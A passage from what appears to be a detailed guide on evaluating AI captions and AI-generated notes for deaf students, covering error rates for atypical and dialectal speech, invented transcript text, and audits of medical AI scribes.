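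Trust was a poor guide to accuracy, however. Compared with professional CART transcripts, the captions of the doctors' speech had a WER of 12.7% to 16.7%, depending on the participant. Some of those differences may be harmless, because CART captioners condense a little. One participant, whose captions differed from the CART text by about one word in eight, said, "I felt confident nothing important was missed", but had no way of knowing. The team didn't test what participants had understood, and no participant used CART for comparison.

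The way the team asked its questions may also have raised the scores. Participants were satisfied in 76% of the ratings they gave after each visit, but in the closing interview, where a member of the team that built the system read the questions aloud, all ten said they were satisfied. An evaluator should collect ratings privately, without the vendor in the room.

People who have used AI captions for longer and for more purposes are less satisfied. In the American Foundation for the Blind's survey, which Hanuschock and Silverman reported in August 2026, 4% of users called AI captions extremely accurate, 53% mostly accurate and 42% somewhat accurate. Among disabled users, 67% preferred human captions, compared with 60% of non-disabled users. Caption mistakes had harmed 13 deaf and hard of hearing users, or 24% of that group, compared with 4% of non-disabled users. Hearing people can often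 tell when a caption is wrong, and they may use captions when less is at stake.

The 24% is a rough figure because the group was so small, and it covers everything from online videos to lectures. Caption scores and clip ratings also miss the burden of requesting captions or setting them up. In the survey, 47% of deaf and hard of hearing people who use AI captions every day have to do this at least half the time. A classroom trial should record who turns the captions on, and what the student misses when nobody does.

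### CART against automatic captions

No published trial seems to have compared how well deaf readers understand CART and current automatic captions. The one direct comparison that did measure comprehension dates from 2009. For *Comparative Analysis of Real Time Text Generation and Information Display Methods*, researchers at Rochester Institute of Technology and Georgia Tech tested CART, C-Print and speech recognition with 108 students. In the abstract, they call speech recognition an effective service, "both educationally and cost wise", but give no comprehension scores for any of the three. According to the project's entry on Grantome, a database of research grants, they planned to use Dragon NaturallySpeaking 8, a dictation program for personal computers. The scores would be weak evidence about today's software or about captioning a seminar with fifteen speakers.

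Kushalnagar's team reached nearly the opposite conclusion four years later. In their study, 48 students, half of them deaf or hard of hearing, read two-minute samples of CART, Dragon's automatic captions, and captions typed jointly by a group of students, all from the same lecture. On a five-point scale for how easy the captions were to follow, CART averaged 3.09, the group's captions 3.15 and the automatic ones 2.19. Eye tracking showed that 44 of the 48 students repeatedly reread the automatic captions, while 16 did so with CART. Dragon ran 7.9 seconds behind and produced only 71 words a minute, so modern systems would surely do much better. The team didn't test comprehension.

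Comprehension tests are practicable, since researchers have already used them with human captions. *Effect of video tutorial delivery method on D/HH students' content comprehension* cites a review of seven experiments, four of them with live captions, in which captions helped deaf college students understand and remember science lessons. Elliot, Stinson and Easton (2008), in *College Students' Learning with C-Print's Educational Software and Automatic Speech Recognition*, found no significant difference in how well students understood their instructors with C-Print and with interpreters and note-takers. In another experiment by Stinson's group, described in *On the Coexistence of Captions and Sign Language as Accessibility Solutions*, high school students remembered more of a lecture with C-Print than with an interpreter, while university students did equally well with both. How much the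 students remembered also depended on how well they read, which is a further reason to include an English test.

The Clear2Connect Coalition opposed the FCC's approval of automatic telephone captions, objecting that MITRE had tested them on a small sample in ideal laboratory conditions and had used different methods for different technologies (Speech Technology, *Clear2Connect Coalition Strongly Opposes FCC Decision on Captioning with Automatic Speech Recognition*). Six years after the approval, MITRE acknowledged in *Telephone Caption Quality Measures and Metrics* (2024) that nobody was measuring captioned calls against any standard for accuracy, delay or overall effectiveness.

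## Measuring errors for atypical and dialectal speech

Readers may rate captions highly even when the software drops most of what one student says, because they can't tell what is missing. An evaluator therefore has to measure errors separately for speakers whose speech the software often gets wrong.

Many of these speakers have atypical speech, meaning speech altered by a disability or condition. People with dysarthria have poor control of the speech muscles, often because of cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). People who stutter repeat or draw out sounds, or get stuck in silent blocks. Aphasia, usually caused by a stroke, makes it hard to find words and build sentences. Deafness can also change how a person speaks.

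Software also makes more errors on some dialects and accents. A deaf classmate who reads the captions needs these speakers' words as much as anyone else's, even though a dialect is not a disability and doesn't entitle the speakers themselves to an accommodation.

### Why recognition fails some speakers

Few of the recordings used to train speech recognition models contain atypical speech. Until 2023 the largest public English collection suitable for standard tests of dysarthric speech held 22 hours from 16 people, according to Zheng, Phukon and colleagues (2025) in *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge*. OpenAI trained Whisper large-v3 on about five million hours, as Condado and Lobo (2026) note in *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities*. Between 2008 and 2023 the lowest published error rates fell to a third of their old level for dysarthric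 speakers and to a fifth for other people, so the ratio between the two groups' error rates grew by two thirds.

Unusual timing and sounds also cause errors. Models trained on fluent speech rely on smooth transitions between sounds and on grammatical word order, and *On the Difficulty of Token-Level Modeling of Dysfluency and Fluency Shaping Artifacts* (2025) explains that repetitions, drawn-out sounds and blocks disrupt both. When Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested six services for *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Microsoft's default setting stopped transcribing during the long pauses of people with aphasia, so they had to switch modes.

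Many systems use the surrounding words to interpret an unclear sound, so they may turn atypical speech into a likely sentence that the speaker never said. *WhisperD* (2025) gives an example from dementia speech in which the highest-scoring word sequence began "Water is the picture", but Whisper's final text began "This is the picture". In *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025), a man with severe dysarthria read "The misguided souls have lost their way". OpenAI's GPT-4o transcribed this as "The soldiers have lost", which someone reading it as a caption would have no reason to doubt.

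### How to measure the gap

A single error rate for a whole class hides these failures because most of the words come from people whose speech the software handles well. The evaluator can measure the gap in four steps.

1. Give every speaker the same material. Each person reads one passage aloud and answers the same questions, so that a difference in topic can't pass for a difference in speech. The passage must also be new to the software. Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, tested a model on people it had never processed before, and it got 2.6% of characters wrong in sentences from its training data but 6.4% in new ones.
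2. Calculate the WER for each speaker, then average across speakers. If the evaluator pools all the words instead, the people who talk most decide the result. Mei and colleagues' pooled error rates were 4 to 9 percentage points lower than their averages across recordings.
3. Report both the difference and the ratio between the groups' averages.
4. Choose a usable limit before the test and report the share of speakers above it. Microsoft's guidance, as *The AI Act in a law enforcement context* cites it, treats a WER of 5% to 10% as good, 20% as acceptable and 30% or more as poor.

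The numbers below are invented. Six people with typical speech and six with atypical speech take the same test before and after a software update.

| Version | Typical speech: each person's WER | Atypical speech: each person's WER | Difference of averages | Ratio of averages | People above 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 8% (average 5%) | 5, 6, 9, 14, 32, 54% (average 20%) | 15 points | 4 | 2, both atypical |
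| After | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3% (average 2%) | 2, 3, 5, 8, 24, 30% (average 12%) | 10 points | 6 | 2, both atypical |

The gap narrowed after the update when measured as a difference but widened when measured as a ratio, so a vendor could truthfully quote whichever figure looked better. The last column matters most to the two people concerned, because the software was unusable for them before the update and still is.

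Six people per group is too few for a reliable average. Nguyen and colleagues had four speakers with stroke in one test, and the 95% interval for their average character error rate ran from 3% to 17%. They advise evaluators to count speakers rather than recordings, because even a thousand clips from four people describe only those four. Even if none of 30 speakers exceeds the error limit, the true share of speakers who would exceed it could be as high as about 10%.

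The hypothetical biology course has only one student who stutters, so the evaluator can't calculate a group average. The evaluator can instead compare that student's error rate with the range among classmates who answer the same questions, then test a panel of volunteers from across campus to see whether the software has a wider problem.

### Dysarthria

In September 2025, Alsayegh and Masood tested eight commercial services on 732 short recordings from eight people with dysarthria. All the speakers wore a microphone close to the mouth, which makes speech easier to transcribe than it would be in a seminar room.

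| Severity | Speakers | Average WER, best service | Average WER, worst service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2 | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Moderate | 2 | 17.7% | 31.6% |
| Severe | 4 | 51.8% | 68.8% |

Error rates varied widely even among people with the same severity label, averaging 49% across the eight services for one speaker in the severe group and 78% for another. About 10% of transcripts for severe dysarthria were entirely correct and 28% were entirely wrong, so a caption reader would get some of the speaker's sentences perfectly and lose others altogether. Because there were only eight speakers, the table is better evidence of how steeply accuracy falls with severity than of the exact error rate for any group.

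Training on more atypical speech greatly reduces recognition errors. The Speech Accessibility Project at the University of Illinois collects recordings from people with speech disabilities and runs competitions for recognition software. For its first challenge, in 2025, it released recordings from 524 people and scored the entries on people who were not in the training data. The winning entry had a WER of 8.1%, compared with 17.8% for an unmodified version of Whisper. But its WER still varied widely among speakers with Parkinson's disease, averaging 9.6% with a standard deviation of 14 points, so some of them must have had rates far above the average.

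About three quarters of the recordings in that challenge came from people with Parkinson's disease. The Speech Accessibility Project (2026) says its second challenge covers more varied speech and includes live recognition. Only 13 of the 193 speakers in the hidden test sets have Parkinson's disease, while 66 have ALS and 58 have cerebral palsy. Nguyen and colleagues' best entry had a WER of 11.7% on the first of those sets, against 21.5% for the organisers' baseline. Because the mix of speakers changed, the rise in WER from 8.1% to 11.7% does not show that recognition got worse.

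Nguyen and colleagues also grouped 124 new speakers by how poorly standard Whisper transcribed them. On sentences that were not in the training data, extra training on impaired speech cut character errors by 20% for the easiest group and 41% for the hardest. But the hardest group, 26 people or about a fifth of the speakers, still had 31% of their characters transcribed wrongly, down from 52%.

The team's later live entries were nearly as accurate as the versions that processed whole recordings, with about 8% of characters wrong. They ran on ordinary processors and took a median of about 0.4 seconds to show the first word that stayed on screen.

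A newer version of a product can be less accurate for these speakers. On the final test of the 2025 challenge, Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 22.8%, compared with 17.8% for the older large-v2. Evaluators should therefore keep the recordings, with the speakers' permission, and use them to repeat the test whenever the vendor updates its software.

### Stuttering

A correct transcript of stuttered speech can be verbatim, keeping repeats and fillers ("I I want to um go"), or intended, leaving them out ("I want to go"). The choice affects which software scores best. In *What Counts as an Error?*, Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026) scored eleven publicly available models against both kinds of transcript, using 3,430 clips of people who stutter.

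| Model | WER against intended words | WER against verbatim words |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Canary | 13.9% (1st of 11) | 22.0% (2nd) |
| Whisper large-v3 | 16.1% (2nd) | 25.0% (3rd) |
| NVIDIA CTC | 27.4% (5th) | 17.2% (1st) |

Canary and Whisper generate each word partly from the words before it, which helps them leave out repeats. The CTC model relies more on the sound at each moment, so it keeps the repeats. Relying on earlier words can also introduce errors. In one clip, the speaker meant "for as long as I was in the workforce", but the transcript read "for long-standing the workforce".

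The person who stutters should choose whether a transcript is verbatim or shows only the intended words, and the evaluator should score against that choice. A student in a seminar would probably prefer the intended words, but a speech therapist would need the verbatim ones. The 2025 Speech Accessibility Project challenge scored each clip against whichever reference gave the lower error rate. This is a fair way to rank models, but captions that display every repeat can get a perfect score even if the student doesn't want the repeats shown.

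Toyin and colleagues had no fluent speakers for comparison, so their figures don't show how many errors came from the stutter. *Comparison of performance of automatic recognizers for stutters in speech* (2024) has a similar weakness. It reports a word error rate of 24.7% for Whisper on stuttered speech and compares it with 12.8% on other collections, where people said different things under different conditions.

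Error rates also depend on the type of stutter. In Toyin and colleagues' test, drawn-out sounds caused the fewest errors, and repeated phrases or parts of syllables caused the most. The biology student's own recordings are therefore better evidence than an average for people who stutter.

### Aphasia and invented text

Mei and colleagues tested six transcription services on interviews in which 321 people with aphasia and 216 people without it retold stories and described pictures. All six services had a higher WER for people with aphasia, by 6 to 10 percentage points. Rev AI, the most accurate, had a WER of 12% for people with aphasia and 6% for the others, and Microsoft, the least accurate, had 17% and 9%. The gap remained when the team compared recordings with similar background noise and length, from speakers of similar age, gender, race and education. This is the best-matched comparison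 for any of the speech conditions, though the transcripts date from October 2023.

The errors may also fall on important words. In *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Aphasia*, Kollapally and Akers fine-tuned four open models on aphasic speech and tested them on 21 minutes of recordings. The best had a median WER of about 21%, and all four underrepresented verbs, according to *Task-Dependent Linguistic Measures in Aphasia Discourse* (2026). A missing verb is hard to infer from context, but 21 minutes of speech is too little to establish how often verbs go missing.

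Recognition software can also invent text. In a 2024 study of Whisper, Allison Koenecke and colleagues found that about 1% of transcripts contained phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Condado and Lobo note that this happened more often in transcripts of speakers with aphasia. Koenecke's team linked the errors to long stretches without speech and judged more than a third of them harmful, such as those that described violence. The team tested 2023 versions of Whisper, so the rate for today's products may differ.

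Later models have failed in other ways. In Alsayegh and Masood's 2025 test, GPT-4o returned non-English text for 38 of the 284 clips of severe dysarthria. When one speaker read "Usually minus several buttons", it produced something like Welsh. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash once output about 4,000 words, mostly repetition, for an eight-word sentence.

WER can hide such output. Alsayegh and Masood capped each clip's error rate at 100%, as many researchers do, to stop a single extreme transcript from dominating the average. Under that cap, 4,000 invented words count the same as an empty caption. But a reader can recognise an empty caption as a gap, while an invented sentence attributes to the speaker something they never said. The evaluator should therefore search for every run of four or more words that has no counterpart in the reference, have a person listen to the audio at that point, and report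 the number of inventions per hour for each group of speakers. The search should include silences, since a student in a long block may still be producing sound that the software transcribes as words.

### Deaf speakers

*Quantification of Automatic Speech Recognition System Performance* (Zhao, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI on 850 recordings. The average word error rate (WER) was 52.6% for 24 deaf and hard of hearing speakers, more than ten times the 5.0% for nine hearing speakers.

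That average covers people with very different speech. The error rate was 9.5% for deaf speakers with highly intelligible speech, which was comparable to the hearing group, but 46.6% for those with medium intelligibility and 85.9% for those with low intelligibility. The rate was 80.5% for people who lost their hearing before they learned to speak and 37.1% for those who lost it later. It was 19.7% for people who mainly speak and 70.2% for people who mainly sign.

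A disability office therefore can't predict whether the software will recognise a student's speech from knowing that the student is deaf. Testing it on a five-minute recording of the student speaking, made in the room with the usual microphone, would be more informative. Software that captions a lecturer very well for a deaf student may produce almost nothing usable when that student speaks, and a second deaf student in the class would miss those remarks.

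### African American English and regional accents

In the best-known audit of dialect errors, from 2020, Koenecke and colleagues ran interviews with Black and White Americans through systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. *Evaluating the Accessibility of Automatic Speech Recognition Technology Across Accents* reports that the average WER was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers. The gap was about as large when speakers from both groups said identical phrases, which suggested that the systems had trouble with the sounds of African American English rather than its grammar or vocabulary.

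These companies have replaced their 2020 systems, so the audit is more useful as a model for testing than as a guide to current error rates. Results also differ between products. Earlier research summarised in the same paper found a significant gap across races and dialects in YouTube's automatic captions but no significant gap by race in Microsoft's Bing Speech. A university has to test the product it plans to buy with the accents common on its own campus, including regional ones.

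Someone fluent in the dialect should check the reference transcript. In African American English, for example, "he be working" means that he usually works. A transcriber who "corrects" it to "he's working" changes the meaning, and accurate captions would then count as errors.

### Testing the human captioner on the same speakers

People also make mistakes on atypical and dialectal speech, so a fair test has to measure the human captioner on the same speech as the AI. In 2019 the linguist Taylor Jones and colleagues published an experiment with 27 court reporters in Philadelphia, whose certification required at least 95% accuracy. The reporters transcribed recordings of everyday sentences in African American English. They got about 83% of the words right but only about 60% of the sentences entirely right, and nearly a third of the transcripts changed who did what, when or where. They correctly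 paraphrased what they had heard about a third of the time. Their accuracy in court may be higher, because there they hear sentences in context and can ask people to repeat them.

*Evidence and Assessing Verbatim Transcription Quality* (Walker, 2026), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book, compared human and AI transcription by private services that American lawyers and courts use. Both made more mistakes on Black English than on Standard American English, and the mistakes often changed or obscured the meaning in ways that mattered legally. The services worked from recordings, so live captioning of the same speech might be worse.

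Whether people or software transcribe atypical speech more accurately depends on the speaker. In a small pilot for *Automatic Speech Recognition and Acoustic Analysis for Dysarthria Assessment in Telerehabilitation*, Whisper transcribed one patient better than most untrained listeners, but did worse than every listener on another patient's sentences. The listeners were not native English speakers, which may have made the software look better. An older paper, *Towards more robust speech interactions for deaf and hard of hearing users*, describes some deaf speech as too difficult for both software and human listeners.

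People usually understand atypical speech better when they know the speaker. Paulo Condado, who has cerebral palsy, is hard for strangers to understand, but Fernando Lobo, a colleague of more than 25 years, understands him almost perfectly. When Condado took Lobo's database course, a classmate who knew his speech repeated his questions. The evaluator should test both a captioner who has worked with the student all term and a substitute who has never met the student, because a university that uses an agency may send either.

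### When both services are worse for the same speaker

Suppose a student with dysarthria takes part in the seminar. The captioner gets 28% of the student's words wrong and the software gets 29% wrong, while both get 4% wrong for everyone else. The software would pass a test that only compares it with the captioner, because their error rates are within one percentage point for every speaker, but a deaf classmate could not follow the student with either service.

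The law compares a disabled person's access with other people's, so the evaluator can't use the human error rate as the pass mark in this case and should also ask hearing classmates to write down what the student said. If the classmates understand most of it, both captioning services fail the deaf reader. If they understand little of it, the deaf reader may be no worse off, but the student who spoke hasn't been able to take part, and better captions alone won't solve that. The student might need someone to repeat their remarks, a speech device, or time to type.

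Two services with the same error rate can also make different kinds of errors, since a captioner can mark a gap where software would guess. An evaluator should count how many of each service's errors left a visible gap and how many produced a false sentence. If both have a word error rate (WER) of about 30% but most of the captioner's errors are marked gaps, the captioner is safer.

Poor human results shouldn't automatically favour the software either. If a captioner struggles with African American English, the university has a reason to train them or hire captioners who know it. Replacing them with software that has the same weakness would remove the person who could learn the dialect. Where the software is clearly better for a particular speaker, the university could reasonably use it for that speaker's remarks and keep a captioner in the room to correct it.

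### Remedies and who has to do the work

An operator can sometimes reduce errors without asking anything more of the speaker, by setting the language, choosing a mode that doesn't stop at pauses, and instructing the model to write down exactly what it hears. In Alsayegh and Masood's test, a short instruction like this cut GPT-4o's error rate on severe dysarthria from 60% to about 53%, mainly by stopping it from switching to other languages. The same instruction didn't help Google's Gemini models and sometimes made them worse, so each product needs to be tested separately.

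Vocabulary lists also create work for staff, but they solve a different problem. *Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models for Multilingual Pathology Report Generation* reports that a written description of the context cut Whisper's character error rate on doctors' dictation from 34% to 7%. Those recordings were full of specialised terms, and the test was not about atypical speech. Alsayegh and Masood found no benefit from a version of Deepgram's software built for medical vocabulary, which had a WER of 23.8% on moderate dysarthria, against 21.8% for the standard version. A list of biology terms might help the software choose "meiosis" for a student with a stutter, but it won't help much when the software can't make out the sounds at all.

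Personal adaptation trains the software on one person's voice, and it can work well. Condado wrote and recorded 765 sentences, 3 hours and 22 minutes of speech, and used them to adapt Whisper. Lobo then wrote 100 different sentences for the test, and Condado recorded them on another day. The WER on these sentences fell from 30.4% to 12.4%. Condado now uses the model in a phone app that repeats his words in a synthetic voice, on average 1.85 seconds after he finishes speaking. He is a computer scientist and adapted the model on a powerful desktop computer, so few students could do this alone.

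Wu and Jain (2025), in *EvolveCaptions*, tried to reduce the speaker's share of the work of adapting captions to their speech. Twelve deaf and hard of hearing people read scripts aloud while a hearing partner corrected the captions. The system then generated short phrases containing the words it had missed, the speaker recorded them, and the software used the recordings to adapt before the next script. After about an hour, the captions' error rate had fallen by an average of 30%, and each speaker had recorded only about five minutes of phrases.

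The 30% reduction is relative, so an error rate of 40% would fall to 28%. One participant's error rate fell from over 100% to 63%, a large improvement but still unusable. The hearing partners made an average of 72 corrections or highlights, roughly three for each minute of reading. A classmate who did that in a seminar would probably miss part of the discussion, as the volunteer correctors in Kuhn and colleagues' 2025 study did.

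The EvolveCaptions tests all used scripted speech, and conversation is harder to transcribe. *Transforming Speech-Language Pathology with AI* cites research in which even personally adapted models made more errors on conversation than on reading, though adding samples of conversation to the training improved them. Nguyen and colleagues found that a speaker's recordings helped most with sentences the speaker had already recorded. For people in the training data, the model got 0.75% of characters wrong on sentences they had recorded and 5.0% on new ones. Students may therefore benefit more from recording the course's key terms than from recording general text, and the evaluator has to test the adapted model on spontaneous remarks that the student never recorded.

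Atypical speech is easier to recognize when the vocabulary is very small. In *Case Report*, software tailored to one patient with severe dysarthria and aphasia was tested on only 13 words. It identified the right word in 73% of 936 recordings, while twelve rehabilitation professionals averaged 57% on a smaller sample. Software like this could help a person ask someone to open a door, but it could not caption what they say in a seminar.

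A human captioner who knows the speaker needs no recordings. One EvolveCaptions participant said that Zoom's automatic captions couldn't capture her voice, but CART captioners could because they were more familiar with it. The university can build that familiarity by assigning the same captioner to the same class every week and giving the captioner time to talk with the student before term.

The evaluator should note the burden of each remedy as well as its accuracy, including the minutes the student spent recording, the corrections other people made, and how often someone had to repeat the process after an update. The evaluator should also note who holds the voice data, since a recording of atypical speech can reveal a health condition. For this reason, Condado and Lobo kept all processing on a computer that Condado controls. A student who stutters and has never asked for an accommodation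 may not want to make recordings or let classmates know that the software needs special training to recognize their speech. If the student declines, the university must still give the deaf classmate a usable account of what that student says.

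## Testing AI notes and summaries

Captions should contain everything people say, but notes leave most of it out on purpose. An hour-long lecture has about 9,000 words, and good notes on it might have 600. Scored against the reference transcript, those notes would have a WER of at least 93%.

The WER of a transcript is also a poor guide to the quality of the notes made from it. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) tested medical notes that GPT-4 wrote many times from the same 25 transcripts, under different instructions. In one series, the first set of notes left out 61 statements that could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment. After several rounds of rewriting the instructions, the notes left out no such statements. The transcripts' WER would have been the same for both sets of notes. A low WER therefore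 doesn't guarantee good notes, though transcript errors can still spoil them.

### The point-list test

The evaluator can instead check the notes against a list of what a good note-taker would have written down.

1. Two people who know the subject, such as the lecturer and a trained note-taker, separately go through the whole recording and the slides. Each lists the points worth recording, before seeing any notes. A point is one statement that notes can get right or wrong, such as "sister chromatids separate in meiosis II".
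2. They compare lists, settle the differences, and write down how many points appeared on only one list. If a quarter did, they disagree about what good notes contain, and a gap of two or three points between the services means little.
3. They mark the essential points: whatever an exam question or assignment depends on, deadlines, safety rules, and anything the lecturer said wrongly and then corrected.
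4. Somebody else puts the human and AI notes into the same plain format and removes product names and time stamps. Diagrams stay in, redrawn if necessary, because a person can copy the board and software that receives only sound can't.
5. Two markers who don't know which notes came from a person mark each listed point as kept, missing or wrong. They then read the notes line by line and count as invented any statement that neither the recording nor the slides support.
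6. The markers guess which notes the software wrote. If they are nearly always right, the marking wasn't really blind, and the results should mention it.

The evaluator also records when each set of notes reached the student. AI notes will often arrive sooner, since a volunteer's can take a day or more.

### A worked example with 40 points

In this invented example, the biology lecturer spends an hour on meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, and the two listers agree on 40 points.

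| | Note-taker's notes | AI notes |
|---|---|---|
| Points kept | 31 | 36 |
| Points missing | 8 | 3 |
| Points wrong | 1 | 1 |
| Statements invented | 0 | 2 |
| Essential points kept, out of 5 | 5 | 4 |

The AI notes contain 90% of the points and the note-taker's notes contain 78%, so the AI notes score higher overall. But halfway through the lecture, a student asked how to tell whether a chromosome error happened in the first or second division. The lecturer answered that an error in the first leaves a cell with two different versions of the chromosome, one from each parent, while an error in the second leaves two copies of the same version. He or she added that the long exam question would be about this.

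The AI notes cover the exchange in one sentence: "Errors in meiosis I or meiosis II can produce cells with an extra or missing chromosome." The sentence is true and reads well, so a student revising from it would not suspect a gap, but could memorize the notes and still fail the long question.

The human note-taker could as easily have missed the answer. The total would not show either omission, so the evaluator should print every missing essential point in full below the table. One lecture also has too few essential points to judge a service. Twelve sessions with five essential points each would give 60, and even if the AI notes contained all 60, the true share they miss could still be as high as about 5%.

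### Omissions and inventions in medical notes

The closest evidence comes from medicine, where many doctors now use AI scribes, products that record an appointment and draft the note.

*Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) used scripts based on 11 real outpatient appointments. A researcher read the patient's lines and a junior doctor read the physician's while one of two commercial AI scribes ran. The junior doctors then checked the 44 draft notes and found 127 errors in 31 of them. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's.

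Biro and colleagues suggest that omissions may be the hardest errors for a doctor to catch because the doctor must remember what the patient said to notice them, while a false statement is visible in the notes. A student who missed part of the class has no such memory to check the notes against. The point list solves this problem for the evaluator because markers look for each point instead of relying on memory.

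The audit by Asgari and colleagues was much larger. Two doctors compared each of 450 notes with its transcript, sentence by sentence. Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.5%) contained something the transcript didn't support. The notes also left out 1,712 of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts (3.5%). The doctors judged 44% of the inventions serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment, against 17% of the omissions. Each invention was therefore more likely to cause harm, as the team concludes, but omissions were so much more common that they accounted for more of the serious errors (286, against 84 inventions).

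The team develops a note-writing product and tested only a 2023 version of GPT-4. It also cites an earlier finding that human-written medical notes average one error and four omissions, so an AI note with a few gaps may be no worse than the note it replaces.

The newest audit, *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes on sale in 2026, which produced 565 notes. An AI model searched each note twelve times for possible errors. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each error the first model had rated important enough to check, and a third settled their disagreements. Of 5,898 possible errors, 618 survived, and 31.3% of the notes had at least one of these. A doctor on the team, judging blind, upheld 20 of 21 sampled errors, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample.

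About a fifth of the errors were names, sexes or dates that a patient's record might have supplied, and without them the rate falls to 24.8%. Several of the others have obvious counterparts in a lecture:

- A doctor proposed a thumb splint and at once corrected it to an arm brace, and two products recorded the thumb splint as fitted. A lecturer who says "mitosis, sorry, meiosis" invites the same mistake.
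- A choice between two antibiotics became two prescriptions. In a course, a choice of two essay titles could become two essays.
- "Yesterday" became a specific calendar date. "The Friday after reading week" could become the wrong deadline.
- One product left out diagnoses that the doctor had stated aloud, in 22 of the consultations. In one, the note kept the advice for gastroenteritis but never mentioned gastroenteritis, which is much the same failure as the missing meiosis answer.

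### How the marking rule changes the count

Fox and colleagues also tested how much their figures depended on the reviewers' instructions. They had the same model review 1,295 of the possible errors twice. The model confirmed 9.3% when told to reject any error it could defensibly reject, and 79.0% when told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of notes with at least one error rose from 28% under the first instruction to 97% under the second.

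Differences in marking rules explain much of the disagreement between published figures. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* reports that hallucination rates in studies of medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%. A vendor's error rate therefore means very little without the marking rules used to calculate it. A university can't compare its own rate for AI notes with somebody else's rate for human notes, because the same markers have to apply the same rules to both.

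The rules have to settle in advance whether a point counts as kept if it appears under the wrong heading. Fox and colleagues counted a fact as present wherever it appeared in the note, and when they examined 40 omissions that their reviewers had rejected, 10 depended on that choice. For a student, a sensible rule is that a point counts if somebody revising the topic would find it. The rules also have to cover vague versions of a point, such as the AI's sentence on meiosis. If the list includes "how to tell an error in meiosis I from one in meiosis II" and the notes only mention both divisions, the point should count as missing.

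Language models can do part of the marking. In a companion study that Fox and colleagues summarise, AI judges were good at telling notes with added or altered content from clean ones, scoring 0.79 to 0.94 on a measure where 0.5 is chance. They scored only 0.50 to 0.63 on notes with something missing. The better of two improved methods listed the facts in the transcript, then looked for each one in the note. It caught only 37% of the notes with an omission.

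People should therefore mark which points the notes kept and which they missed, while a model does a first search for invented statements. A model that is given the finished list of points has an easier job than those judges did. To check whether it is good enough, the evaluator can delete known points from some notes and count how many of the deletions the model reports.

### AI notes against notes written by people

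Of the three audits, only the one by Asgari and colleagues included notes written by people. In one of its 18 experiments, clinicians on the team wrote notes from the transcripts as a benchmark for GPT-4's. In April 2026, Ashok Reddy and colleagues at the US Veterans Health Administration published a study whose main purpose was to compare AI notes with human ones. According to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), 11 AI products and 18 clinicians, including doctors, pharmacists and nurses, wrote notes from recordings of the same five staged primary care visits. Thirty raters who didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each note scored the notes on ten qualities, including accuracy, thoroughness and organisation.

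The clinicians' notes scored higher than the software's on all five visits. The gap was widest on a visit about back pain with background noise. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports average scores for that visit of 43.8 out of 50 for the clinicians and 20.3 for the software. Gaps were also wider when a speaker wore a mask, according to The Hospitalist. The clinicians were not professional scribes, who might have scored higher.

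Noise hurt the AI notes, as it does speech recognition, so they may also be worse in the biology labs. The researchers' contracts kept them from interpreting results for individual vendors, though, so the average may hide a good product. Overall ratings can also be unreliable. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which pairs of raters scored 220 emergency notes on the original version of this scale, and their scores had a correlation of only 0.07. Reddy's averages over many raters are more reliable, but they don't show which facts were missing.

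Other comparisons are more favourable to AI notes. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, AI notes on 18 appointments averaged 37.1 out of 40, compared with 34.6 for clinicians' notes on the same appointments. The AI notes were better organised and more thorough, but very slightly less accurate. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, a vendor's study, physicians' notes scored modestly higher overall. Raters found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes.

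*Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* summarises a comparison of AI notes with those of human scribes. This is the closest comparison to a note-taking service, because scribes are paid to write for somebody else. Across 710 emergency visits, one AI product's notes were about as good as the scribes' for adult patients and worse for children. But the doctors typed more of the note themselves when they used the AI, and a student who needs a note-taker can't make up the difference that way.

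### What carries over to a student's notes

The kinds of error found in medical notes probably carry over to lecture notes, since they come from asking a language model to condense a conversation. The software's limit of recording only what people say aloud probably carries over too. If a doctor notices a rash without mentioning it, the note omits the rash, and if a lecturer points at a graph and says "so it drops off here", the notes don't show what drops off or where.

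The rates for medical scribes don't carry over to class notes. A medical note follows a fixed template that specifies what the model should extract, while every lecture has its own structure. Lectures are also longer than most appointments, and seminars have many more speakers. Vendors built these scribes for medicine, and a university will buy a different product. Reddy's human notes came from qualified clinicians who could work from a recording, and AI can more easily outperform a classmate taking notes in real time.

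The biggest difference between AI notes for doctors and AI notes for students is who reads the draft. Doctors were in the room, know the subject and can correct the note before signing it. Students are still learning the subject and have the notes because they couldn't take their own. If a university relies on review to make AI notes safe, the reviewer has to be someone else, such as a teaching assistant who attended the class, and the evaluator should test the corrected notes.

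### Whether AI notes reduce learning

Notes help students in two ways. Writing them makes students select and organise the material during class, which researchers call encoding, and students can study the finished notes later, which researchers call storage. An AI product that writes the notes could give students something to study from but take away the benefit of writing them.

Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement*, tested AI note-taking help with 30 students at the University of Michigan who had said they found note-taking hard. Each watched three lecture videos of about nine minutes and took notes with a different kind of help each time: full structured notes every minute or two, a short summary about every 15 seconds, or only a live transcript. Students could drag any of this text into their own notes. They then answered five questions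 from memory, and afterwards revised their answers with their notes open.

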